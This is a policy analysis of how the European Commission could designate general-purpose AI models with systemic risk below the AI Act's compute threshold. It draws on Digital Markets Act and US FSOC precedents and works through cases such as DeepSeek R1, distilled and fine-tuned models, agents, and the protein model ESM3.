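Under the Digital Markets Act, a company is presumed to meet these conditions if it reaches certain numerical thresholds. For the gateway condition, the thresholds are 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses 10,000 business users, but counts registered users rather than active ones.

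Article 3(8) of the EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a critical brief by a US research centre, cites the legal scholars Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti, who see this power as a way to correct false negatives. Article 3(5) corrects false positives by letting a company above the thresholds contest the presumption that it should be designated. The AI Act allows both kinds of correction to its compute presumption. Under Article 3(8), the Commission cannot rely on a presumption and must prove each of the three conditions for designation separately.

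The European Commission has completed one such case, on iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. It opened the investigation on 5 September 2023, aiming to finish within 12 months, and designated Apple for iPadOS on 29 April 2024. The Commission's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act* (2024) reports that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, while its end-user numbers were close to the threshold and likely to rise. The Commission also found that both groups would find it hard to leave. Apple's *European Digital Markets Act (DMA)* still lists the designation.

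iPadOS therefore only narrowly missed the thresholds. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing power to other companies, are a harder test because they meet neither user threshold. The Commission opened investigations into both on 18 November 2025 and announced on 25 June 2026 that it was minded to designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their turnover, investment, established user bases and the cost of switching to a rival. It adds that AI tools have become a decisive factor when companies choose a cloud service.

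*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the decision was in draft. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that it was still pending on 30 November, although sources expected it within weeks. The cloud cases have already taken more than a year.

ICLE argues that the Commission is confusing size with control over access to customers. It points out that many businesses depend on electricity and payroll software, but that neither controls a business's access to its customers. The objection has some force, although ICLE accepts that the law expressly lists cloud computing among the services the Commission can designate. A designation under the AI Act could face a similar objection if the Commission relied on a model's popularity as evidence that it was highly capable.

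ICLE also expects an equal-treatment challenge, because the Commission did not investigate Google Cloud, the third-largest provider. The Commission would face the same problem if it designated one sub-threshold AI model and left out an equally capable rival.

The Commission has excluded more services that met the thresholds than it has added through Article 3(8). In February 2024 it closed investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service without designating any of them, according to Macfarlanes' *EU Digital Markets Act overview of recent developments*. Two years later it decided against designating Apple Ads and Apple Maps, ten weeks after Apple notified it that they met the thresholds. One likely reason is that companies have a strong incentive to argue for leaving a service out, whereas the Commission must build the case for adding one. AI providers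 have the same incentive.

### Judging financial companies in the United States

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the government rescued the insurer AIG and other firms in the financial crisis. The Council can designate a non-bank company if its financial distress, or the nature of its activities, "could pose a threat" to US financial stability. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then supervises the company, which must meet stricter standards. Like Annex XIII, the law lists factors for the Council to consider, such as a company's debts and its links to other large firms, without giving them weights.

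The Council also has to explain how one company's trouble would spread. It looks at three channels: losses for the company's creditors, falling prices if the company has to sell its assets quickly, and the loss of services that customers could not easily replace.

It designated four companies, the first of them three years after the law passed. All four had left the list by October 2018.

| Company | Designated | Removed | How it ended |
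|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric | 8 July 2013 | 28 June 2016 | Council vote, after the company broke itself up |
| AIG, insurer | 8 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | Council vote |
| Prudential, insurer | 19 September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife, insurer | 18 December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

The designation dates come from Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* confirms that the Council removed three of the designations and that a lawsuit ended MetLife's.

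MetLife won because the judge found that the Council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress, and had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but later dropped the case.

GE Capital's release from designation is the clearest sign that designation can reduce risk. The company sold more than $200 billion of lending assets before the Council released it, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). General Electric may have had other reasons to sell, so designation may not have caused all of the sales.

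AIG's removal was more controversial. One member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council wrote that AIG had little in common with the company it had been in 2007. Gelzinis (2017) replied that the better comparison was with 2013, when the Council designated it. Since then, AIG's assets had fallen only from $549 billion to $500 billion, or about 9%. This is a strong argument about AIG's size, but the Council also removed AIG because other firms had become much less exposed to it.

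Politics affected how long the designations lasted. Braun (2021) links the end of the MetLife and Prudential designations to the Council's change of approach under the first Trump administration. Prudential also benefited from being nearly alone on the list. After the Council released AIG, Prudential complained of an "unbalanced playing field" and asked to be released too. A provider could make the same complaint if the Commission designated only its model.

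### Frequency, evidence and lawsuits

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(8) | Financial Stability Oversight Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must show | Type of service and 45 million users | Three conditions, each proved separately | A possible threat to US financial stability |
| Who produces most of the evidence | The company | The regulator, with input from rivals and customers | The regulator, with data from the company |
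| Designations | 28 | 1, with 2 more pending | 4 |
| Time taken | Ten months for ChatGPT after its published figure passed the threshold | Eight months for iPadOS, over 12 for cloud services | Three years from the law to the first designation |
| How long designations last | Until a year below the threshold | iPadOS still designated | All ended, after between 15 months and just over five years |

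In both the EU and the US, numerical rules have covered far more companies or services than case-by-case judgement has. The European Commission designated 22 services under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, but has since added only one through the case-by-case route in Article 3(8). In the US, Dodd-Frank's $50 billion asset threshold automatically covered some thirty banks, according to American Action Forum's *The Unravelling of FSOC*. The Financial Stability Oversight Council used its judgement to add four non-banks.

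As a rough estimate from a handful of past cases, the Commission might designate a few AI models in the first several years, and each case might take between eight months and a little over a year. The process could be quicker because the AI Act does not require a market investigation before designation, but the Act also sets no deadline. No designation was known 16 months after the Commission's power took effect, which is not unusual, since the Council took more than twice as long to make its first.

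All of the companies that the Commission has investigated under Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act were already gatekeepers for other services, so the Commission had staff who knew them and a channel for requesting information. Under the AI Act, the easiest models to designate would similarly be those below the compute threshold whose providers already have a model in the systemic-risk tier. Designating a capable model from an unfamiliar company would take more work.

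The lawsuits suggest that courts accept designations based on counts more readily than those based on predictions. Zalando lost its case about user numbers, while MetLife won its challenge to the Council's risk assessment. The General Court also annulled the Commission's designation of Facebook Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act. According to ICLE, that judgment requires the Commission to support any prediction about a company's future position with specific evidence in its decision. The Commission would be safer designating an AI model for abilities it has tested than for abilities it expects the model to develop.

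MetLife's case also shows a risk in publishing criteria. EU courts generally hold the Commission to its own guidelines, so if it issued detailed guidance on Annex XIII, a provider could challenge any decision that departed from that guidance without good reason. But vague criteria also draw complaints. The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, called the Council's process a "black box" because the Council had explained so little about why it designated and released companies.

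### Where AI models differ

The other powers apply to companies or to services that last for years. ChatGPT remains designated under the Digital Services Act even when OpenAI changes the model behind it. But a designation under the AI Act applies to one model. Later versions from the same large pre-training run should remain covered, since the Commission counts them as the same model. A model from a new run would need a new designation unless it crossed the compute threshold.

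Suppose a developer replaces its main model every 12 months and the AI Office opens a case two months after a release. The decision would come two months before the replacement if the case took as long as the iPadOS case, and after the replacement if it took as long as the cloud cases. The Commission could reuse much of its evidence and legal reasoning for the next model, but it would have to run the tests again.

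A late designation could still be useful, because providers often keep selling older models. It would be less useful for a model that people can download. GE Capital could reduce its risk by selling assets while the Federal Reserve supervised the whole company. A provider that withdrew a downloadable model could not recall the copies, and its duties under the AI Act would give it no control over how others use them.

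Models are easier to examine than banks or insurers in one respect, because evaluators can run experiments on them. They can give a model the same task hundreds of times and compare the results with those of other models, whereas the Council had to predict how a hypothetical collapse at MetLife would spread through the economy. A model's weights also stay the same unless someone trains it further, while AIG's business changed during its four years on the Council's list. Gathering evidence on a model's abilities could therefore cost much less than investigating a financial company, although the Commission would still have to show how those abilities could cause large-scale harm.

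Short product lives can also make a lawsuit less useful. MetLife, which expected to operate for decades, overturned its designation after about 15 months. An AI provider might have retired its model by then, so it could decide to comply or withdraw the model from the EU instead of suing. It would still have reason to sue if it expected the Commission to designate its later models.

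## Which models does a compute threshold miss, and would designation catch them?

A compute threshold works best when a model's ability comes from one very large training run. Developers have other ways to make a model capable, and several of them add little or nothing to the FLOP count. Five classes of general-purpose model can escape the compute presumption for this reason:

- efficient models that come close to the best ones with much less compute, often with weights that anyone can download;
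- small models that developers train on the output of larger ones;
- models that owe much of their ability to training after the large pre-training run, or to extra computation when someone uses them;
- versions of a model that someone other than its provider has fine-tuned;
- agents, which owe much of their ability to the tools and software around a model.

Designation is the EU's remedy for such cases. Whether it would work for a given class depends on four questions:

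1. Does the model count as general-purpose? If it does not, the Commission cannot designate it.
2. Which criterion in Annex XIII would make the model stand out?
3. Who holds the evidence?
4. Could the Commission decide before the model has spread so widely that duties on its provider achieve little?

Slow designation is a problem for every class of model. Judging by the Commission's record under other laws, a case could take from eight months to more than a year. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies and expects to use its formal powers when dialogue falls short. Dialogue may produce better evidence, but it takes time. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

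### Efficient models near the frontier

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes developers with little compute, including many Chinese companies and companies that release open models. In a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with little compute have a strong reason to get more out of each calculation.

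V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, does significantly better on benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3 70B, though it took about half as much compute to train. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* attributes the difference to better algorithms and perhaps better data. Both models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator who looked only at compute would wrongly rank Llama 3 70B above V3.

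These models easily qualify as general-purpose, since they generate text and were trained with well over 10^23 FLOP. Their benchmark results set them apart, and these fall under point (e) of Annex XIII. If their weights are public, the AI Office can run the tests itself. But designation may come too late, because a provider whose model is below the threshold has no duty to warn the Commission before release and cannot recall the weights afterwards.

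### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, on 20 January 2025. It is a good test case because DeepSeek published enough about its training for outsiders to estimate how much compute it used.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which it had released a month earlier. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion process any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula in the European Commission's guidelines gives

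6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote many answers to each question, a program or another model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and about 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens in total. At about 8 operations per active parameter for each token, the phase took about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of questions per step is a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and halving it would halve the compute estimate.

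DeepSeek published less about the second phase of reinforcement learning. If it used as much compute as the first, the total for R1 is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 45% of the threshold. Even if the true figure were 30% higher, which is the margin of error the Commission allows, R1 would be well below 10^25.

The other ways of estimating compute would have been less reliable:

- Using V3's total parameters in the formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, so this would be a misuse of it.
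- V3's pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours. If the Commission assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, as it did for the image generator in its guidelines, it would get 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the real share at about 23%.
- ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* reports DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 for training R1 on 512 chips. This probably covers only the step from V3 to R1, since Epoch AI puts V3's pre-training alone at about $5.3 million. A regulator who took it as the cost of the whole model would have underestimated the compute roughly twentyfold.

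Annex XIII would have given the Commission the following evidence.

| Point | What outsiders could learn about R1 in early 2025 | How far it supported designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | Unclear, because the two counts point in opposite directions |
| (b) Data | 14.8 trillion tokens for pre-training | Little, because this was typical for a model of its size |
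| (c) Compute | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Against |
| (d) Modality | Text only | Little |
| (e) Benchmarks | Close to OpenAI's o1, one of the most advanced models at the time | Strongly in favour |
| (f) Business users | No published figure for the EU | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | Very rapid growth worldwide, but no published figure for the EU | Somewhat in favour |

On benchmarks, few models in January 2025 came closer than DeepSeek's R1 to the Act's standard of matching the most advanced models. DeepSeek published results for R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results that flatter their own models.

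The Commission would still have had to repeat the tests carefully. A method designed to find high-impact capabilities would have missed the clearest example of them below the compute threshold if it had used the faulty set-up in the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

User numbers were high but hard to use as evidence. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 downloads of DeepSeek's app a day worldwide. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 31 January, DeepSeek's daily traffic was well above that of Claude, Perplexity and Gemini. Neither measure is specific to the EU or separates R1 from the other models behind the app. DeepSeek had records of its own accounts, but not of the customers of companies that ran R1's weights themselves.

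R1 therefore passes on generality, criterion and evidence but fails on timing, because by the end of January people had downloaded the weights and the app had reached a mass audience. In any case, the Commission could not designate any model until August 2025.

#### What regulators did about DeepSeek

The first formal action in the EU came under data-protection law, when Italy's regulator banned DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the regulator found the company's answers inadequate, and DeepSeek had claimed that EU law did not apply to it. Authorities in twelve other member states, including France, Germany and Ireland, opened investigations. South Korea's regulator instead negotiated with DeepSeek, which complied and resumed its service there within ten weeks.

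These cases suggest that a regulator can act within days when a company breaks a rule that already applies to it, but the stricter rules apply only after designation. The cases also concerned personal data, and banning a service does not affect copies of a model's weights.

Under the AI Act, the record on DeepSeek consists of monitoring and statements. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reported on an internal document showing that the AI Office was watching DeepSeek closely over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and noted that the AI Office can designate models based on capabilities. The law firm thought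 it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation. *DeepSeek*, from the US think tank CSIS, expected the treatment of models like R1 to be one of the AI Office's first important decisions on interpreting the Act.

The Commission had not publicly designated R1 by December 2026. Arab 48 notes that the Commission has not named the companies that received its August 2026 requests for information, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek was among them.

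Designating R1 might also have had little immediate effect. The Act gives older models a grace period until August 2027. The European Commission applies this period to a model's whole lifecycle, so it would also cover any later version that DeepSeek built from the same pre-training run.

### Small models that learn from larger ones

Distillation transfers ability with very little compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek produced the final R1 by fine-tuning V3's base model on about 800,000 examples (some 6.4 billion tokens), going through them twice. Most of the examples were worked answers from a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained in the previous step. Epoch AI concludes that a limited amount of such fine-tuning is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

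The same recipe works on much smaller models. Fine-tuning a dense model with 32 billion parameters on those tokens, in two passes, would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. This would add less than 0.1% to the model's training compute if it had originally been trained on 15 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek R1*, a technical commentary, notes that distilling R1 made existing dense models significantly better, and that any developer could do the same because R1's weights were public. The earlier ability tests by Burden and colleagues, in which two such models outscored GPT-4o, support the claim that distillation improves these models.

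Most distilled models count as general-purpose. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights, the Commission includes the compute used to train those weights, which usually puts the total above 10^23 FLOP. A very small student model trained from scratch could fall below that figure and would need an individual assessment.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that smaller variants of a general-purpose model are also general-purpose, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. By the same logic, if a provider distilled its own systemic-risk model into a smaller "student" model, the student would stay in the systemic-risk tier, although whether the original model's compute should count towards a student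 is unsettled. This logic would not place a student in the tier if another company trained it on the original model's outputs.

Benchmarks would again be the main evidence, and data quality under point (b) would help explain the scores. The provider knows which teacher model it used, but an open-source provider outside the systemic-risk tier need not document it for the AI Office. Timing is a bigger problem than for R1 itself, because developers can distill many student models from one strong open model within weeks. The Commission could not realistically run a separate case for each, so it would have to choose the few that were both highly capable and widely used.

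### Ability gained after pre-training or at the time of use

R1 also belongs in this class. Reinforcement learning turned V3, a good general model, into one that rivalled o1, while cumulative compute rose only from about 3.3 × 10^24 to at most about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold misses models like this, which become much more capable with little additional compute. A provider that uses much more compute for reinforcement learning would eventually cross the threshold, because the Commission counts that compute.

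V3 and R1 are probably one model for legal purposes, since DeepSeek developed both from the same pre-training run. Designating V3 would therefore have covered R1. This means the Commission could act early by designating a strong base model before its provider improves it. But the EU courts expect specific evidence for predictions, and in December 2024 the Commission would have had little evidence of what V3 was about to become.

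A compute threshold doesn't count extra computation at the time of use. A reasoning model gives better answers when it can write longer working, and a user can have a model answer the same question many times and pick the best. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, so a user could get 27 answers from R1 for the price of one o1 answer of the same length.

How well a model performs depends on the tester's budget. Point (e) mentions scalability, which could cover this. The provider would know most about how performance improves with spending, but any customer could measure it. If the Commission tested a model on a small budget, it might miss abilities that a well-funded user would find.

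### Versions that someone else modifies

A provider that modifies its own model remains responsible for the result. The European Commission considers anyone else who modifies the model to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses compute as an indication of such a change, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the original model's training compute.

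The Commission made the threshold relative because the compute for a given amount of extra training rises with the size of the model. For a dense model, the parameter count cancels out:

6 × P × D(new) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original), so D(new) > ⅓ × D(original)

A modifier therefore has to train the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 4.9 trillion. The fine-tuning that produced the final R1 used 12.8 billion tokens, counting both passes, which is less than 0.1% of V3's total.

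Modifiers may not know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure:

- one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a systemic-risk model;
- one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The higher figure is roughly the amount of compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

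If another company had turned V3 into R1, its two phases of reinforcement learning would have taken about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate. That is slightly more than a third of V3's compute, so the company would have become a provider. It would have fallen below that threshold if it had used half as many questions per step, and far below it if the Commission had treated the reinforcement-learned versions as teachers and counted only the final fine-tuning. The model and its abilities would have been the same in each case.

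A modifier who meets the test has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

#### Measuring the change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, proposes measuring how a modification changes a model's behaviour. It leaves policymakers to decide how much change is enough for the result to count as a new model.

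Their preferred method compares the two models' ability profiles, using the four areas and the ADeLe scale from the study on generality. The evaluator adds up the differences:

d = Σ |original ability − modified ability|

Suppose one developer raises a model's reasoning score by 0.6, and another then raises its comprehension score by 0.6. The sum of the differences is 1.2, but the largest single difference is 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes gains that build up over several modifications.

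The alternative is to compare answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method corrects for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, unrelated models would agree about 65% of the time. If the two models give the same answer 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

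Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. Profiles are a reasonable way to decide whether a model is new, but they are less useful for finding dangerous models. A modification that taught a model to design toxic chemicals might barely change its general reasoning score. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that profiles are unsuitable for gains in a few specific tasks, and that comparing answers on chosen benchmarks can detect such gains. They also suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, which would show whether a modification had removed its refusals, but leave this for future work.

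The study also casts doubt on compute as a measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Some fine-tuning techniques update only a small part of the model and use much less compute than updating all of it, so the same change in behaviour can take very different amounts of compute. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one. The study proposes experiments that would vary the modification systematically across several models and check whether compute, cost or data predicts the change in behaviour. The Commission based its one-third figure on an expectation, and its guidelines cite no such experiments.

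#### Would designation reach a modified model?

Most modified models remain general-purpose in what they can do, and tests of the altered skill would reveal the dangerous ones. The obstacle is legal, because someone who modifies a model using less than one third of its original training compute is normally not a provider. The Commission would therefore have no one to hold to the duties for the modified version.

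The one-third threshold is only an indication, so the Commission can still find that a smaller change is significant. Someone who strips the refusals from an open model with very little training could change its systemic risk significantly, but the Commission would have to prove this before it could assess the model under Annex XIII. Placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model may fall outside the Act. Others could have copied the model by the time the AI Office found it.

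If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, its provider is a better target, because that provider must assess foreseeable changes to the model. The provider of an open model below the threshold has no such duty, which is a reason to designate that model when many people are building dangerous versions of it.

### Agents

Chapter V of the AI Act applies to models, and an agent is a system. Recital 97 requires models and systems to be kept distinct for legal certainty, but the boundary is not always clear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found that many definitions were ambiguous on this point. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

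Under this definition, the software that lets an agent plan, remember earlier steps and use a web browser is part of the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat better prompts, tools and software that structures a model's reasoning as system-level techniques that leave the model unchanged. Training a model to use tools does change the model, because it alters the parameters.

The distinction between a model and the system built on it can decide who is responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a case in China in which the developers of an application, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, and not the developer of the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the content.

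Suppose a security company builds an agent on another firm's model, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With the right tools, the agent finds software vulnerabilities as well as the best agents do. The European Commission can designate the model but not the agent. It expects providers of models with systemic risk to consider how people use their models in agents. If the model were designated, its provider would have to assess and reduce the risk, although the security company built the tools and has the best evidence of what they achieve.

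The provider could argue that this is unfair because the ability lies in the tools. The Commission could test that claim by giving weaker models the same tools. If they failed, the provider's model would be contributing something important. If they succeeded just as well, designating one model would do little, since the security company could switch to another.

A provider that sells access to its model could respond to designation by monitoring or restricting risky agents, but the provider of an open model could not. The security company would have duties under the rules for AI systems if its product had a high-risk purpose, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that an agent's purpose and risk class can be hard to determine. The Commission could in principle act before an agent spreads, because the model exists before the agent does. To do so, it would need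 to test models with strong tools soon after release, and new tools could still make the results out of date.

### Results for the five classes

| Class | Does it count as general-purpose? | Criterion most likely to reveal it | Who holds the evidence | Could a decision come before it spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient near-frontier models | Yes | (e), benchmarks | Anyone, if the weights are public, and otherwise the provider and its customers | Unlikely for open weights, possible for a model that grows slowly behind an API |
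| Small distilled models | Usually | (e), benchmarks, with (b), data quality, as support | The provider knows the teacher, and anyone can test an open model | Unlikely, because many versions can appear at once |
| Ability from post-training or computation at the time of use | Yes | (e), if testers allow long working and repeated attempts | The provider, and users who can afford the tests | Possible if the Commission has already designated the base model |
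| Fine-tuned versions by others | Usually, but the modifier may not be a provider | (e), with tests of the altered skill | The modifier, who often has no duties towards the AI Office | Very unlikely if the original weights are public |
| Agents | The model does, the agent is a system | (e), autonomy and tools | Mostly the company that builds the agent | Possible, if the Commission tests the model early with strong tools |

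Point (e) is the main basis for designation in every row. Parameter count, data size and compute provide little information about these models, and user numbers become available late. Designation could work for a few prominent models, particularly closed ones, but it is poorly suited to modified versions and distilled models, which are numerous and often have no provider that regulators can easily reach.

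### Rising compute and a higher threshold

As developers use more compute to train models, fewer general-purpose models fall below a fixed threshold. Observers expect tens of models to pass the current threshold, so a new model that rivals the best is more likely to be above it than its counterpart in early 2025 was.

As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given ability with less compute, so abilities that once took more than 10^25 FLOP become available below that threshold. This matters less for the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models, because those models will have improved by then. It matters more for abilities that stay just as dangerous even after more advanced models appear.

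Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP might have caught R1, but it would also have caught Llama 3 70B, a weaker model trained with more compute. Providers of models far from the frontier would then have had to rebut the presumption one by one.

Governments and industry are pressing for a higher threshold, which would move work from providers to the Commission. Suppose the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP.

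| | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP | In the tier unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Usually outside unless the Commission designates it |
| Who must produce the evidence about that model | The provider | The Commission |
| Duty to notify the Commission about it | Yes | No, under the current guidelines |
| Open-source exemption from documentation | Not available | Available on the usual conditions |
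| Compute at which modifying a systemic-risk model makes someone a provider, if its compute is unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A model like R1 | Outside unless designated | Outside unless designated |

Losing notifications may matter as much as the change in the burden of proof. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP now has to tell the Commission before the run starts. Under the higher threshold, the Commission might not hear of the model until its release. It would then have to test the models in this range itself to find the capable ones, with less documentation for the open-source models.

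That testing would be limited more by staff time than by money. The July 2025 count cited by The Stack included 327 models that were certainly or possibly above 10^23 FLOP. At the cost and time limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested for each benchmark, running all six of their benchmarks on all 327 models would cost about $2 million and take one person almost 27 years. Running one cheap benchmark first, and dropping the models that did badly, would reduce the work to between four and five person-years plus the follow-up tests. A small team could do this, but only if testing were its main job.

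Most models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are probably no longer among the most advanced, so supporters of a higher threshold can argue that the Commission would rarely want them back in the tier. But R1 came close to the frontier at 45% of the current threshold. A model that did the same relative to a 10^26 threshold could have used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the present rule would catch it and the higher one would miss it. If thirty models dropped out of the tier and only one in ten was unusually efficient, the Commission would need three designations to bring the efficient ones back. Its record with similar powers suggests it would make about that many in the first several years.

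The Commission could avoid most of this by adding a benchmark condition when raising the threshold. Providers would then have to report any model that passed the required score, whatever its compute. Regnier told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that benchmarks and indicators should supplement the threshold, but the Commission has since set aside its work on the criteria.

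## Can the criteria reach AI models built for biology?

A model must be general-purpose before the Commission can consider designating it. An efficient chatbot clearly meets this condition, but a model built for biology may not, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

Most AI models built for biology work with proteins or DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Developers train a protein model by hiding parts of known proteins and having it fill them in, much as a chatbot learns by predicting words. Scientists can then use the model to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a change or propose new proteins. Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way. Testbiotech's *The convergence of genetic engineering and AI* (2026), a report critical of the technology, describes researchers using AI on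 genomic databases to design new gene variants.

The best-documented example is ESM3, a family of protein models that the US company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it to design a new fluorescent protein, of the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, they made 96 of the model's suggested proteins in the laboratory, picked a dim one unlike any known protein, and had the model improve it in a second round of 96. The brightest result shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative.

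AI models built for biology may be able to cause severe harm despite using relatively little training compute. EvolutionaryScale believed in 2024 that no biological model had used more training compute than ESM3, yet the largest version of ESM3 used only about a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP in the compute presumption. Recital 110 of the AI Act includes lower barriers to weapons development among systemic risks, and a model that can design proteins for medicine could also help someone cause harm. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that such models could pose far greater biosecurity risks than the ones the EU regulates.

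### The argument for designating ESM3

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Taro Qureshi, Jacob Griffith and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven stages, from intention to release, and judge that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that they did not test them by experiment.

They then conclude that the Annex XIII criteria fit, because the criteria mention biological sequences and because peer-reviewed work presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design.

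But Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. Companies can clearly build ESM3 into many products, which satisfies one part of the definition. It is less clear whether ESM3 has "significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", because the Act does not say whether a wide range within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose, since it gives one billion parameters as a sign of generality and even the smallest ESM3 has more. Recital 99 suggests the opposite, because its examples of flexible models handle text, audio, images or video.

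The Commission's guidelines raise the barrier, since their test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues take "language" to mean human language and conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They attribute the problem to both the Act's vague definition and the Commission's narrow reading of it.

Qureshi and colleagues probably read the guidelines correctly, though this is debatable. The Commission counts computer code as text, and a protein sequence is also a string of symbols that follows rules. ESM3 also accepts keywords describing a protein's function, so their claim that it receives no human-language input is slightly too strong. But the Commission gave language priority because of the range of abilities it brings, and protein sequences and a fixed list of keywords do not offer that range.

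The argument that these models are general within biology is stronger. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence to fit a given shape and label a protein's functions. Scientists have used earlier ESM models to improve antibodies and predict the clinical effects of mutations. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* calls one of them "general-purpose", but only relative to other protein models. But the same argument would apply to other specialised models. A weather model can forecast rain, wind and temperature for farmers, airlines and power companies, yet the Commission excludes weather models. The Commission's example, reproduced in Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the compute of the largest ESM3.

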